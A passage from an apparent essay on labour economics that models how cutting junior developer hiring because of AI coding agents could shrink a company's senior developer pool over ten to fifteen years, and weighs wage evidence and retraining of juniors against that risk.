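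A shortage of senior developers would take years to appear. Suppose the accounting-software company has 20 senior developers and loses a tenth of them each year. It hires four juniors a year, and two of them stay for the five years it takes to become senior, so the number of seniors holds steady. The company then cuts junior hiring by 40%, as the firms in the Copilot study did. The number of seniors stays the same for five years, because juniors hired before the cut are still becoming senior. After that, only 1.2 juniors become senior each year, and the number of seniors falls to about 17 ten years after the cut, 15 after fifteen years, and eventually 12.

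One company could fill the gap by recruiting from others, but this wouldn't work if most companies had made the same cut. Each company also has a reason to leave the training to others, since a junior may leave for a better offer once trained. Juniors who are hired may also learn less if agents write their code, as the students in *(Im)Paired Programming* did.

Whether 12 senior developers would be too few depends on how much supervision agents need by then. If better models halved the attention each task needs, 12 people could direct more work than 20 do now. A shortage is most likely if agents become good enough to replace juniors but still need experienced supervisors for a decade or more. Models have improved too quickly for that to be certain, but a company that ends up short of senior developers can't train more in a few months.

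If companies were already short of experienced developers, those developers' pay should be rising. Crane and Soto found no break in coders' average wages around 2022, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay by age or exposure. Companies could also change what juniors do, as IBM says it has, so that juniors learn by specifying tasks and checking agents' work instead of writing routine code. Nobody yet knows whether developers who start this way will be able to find the mistakes that agents miss.
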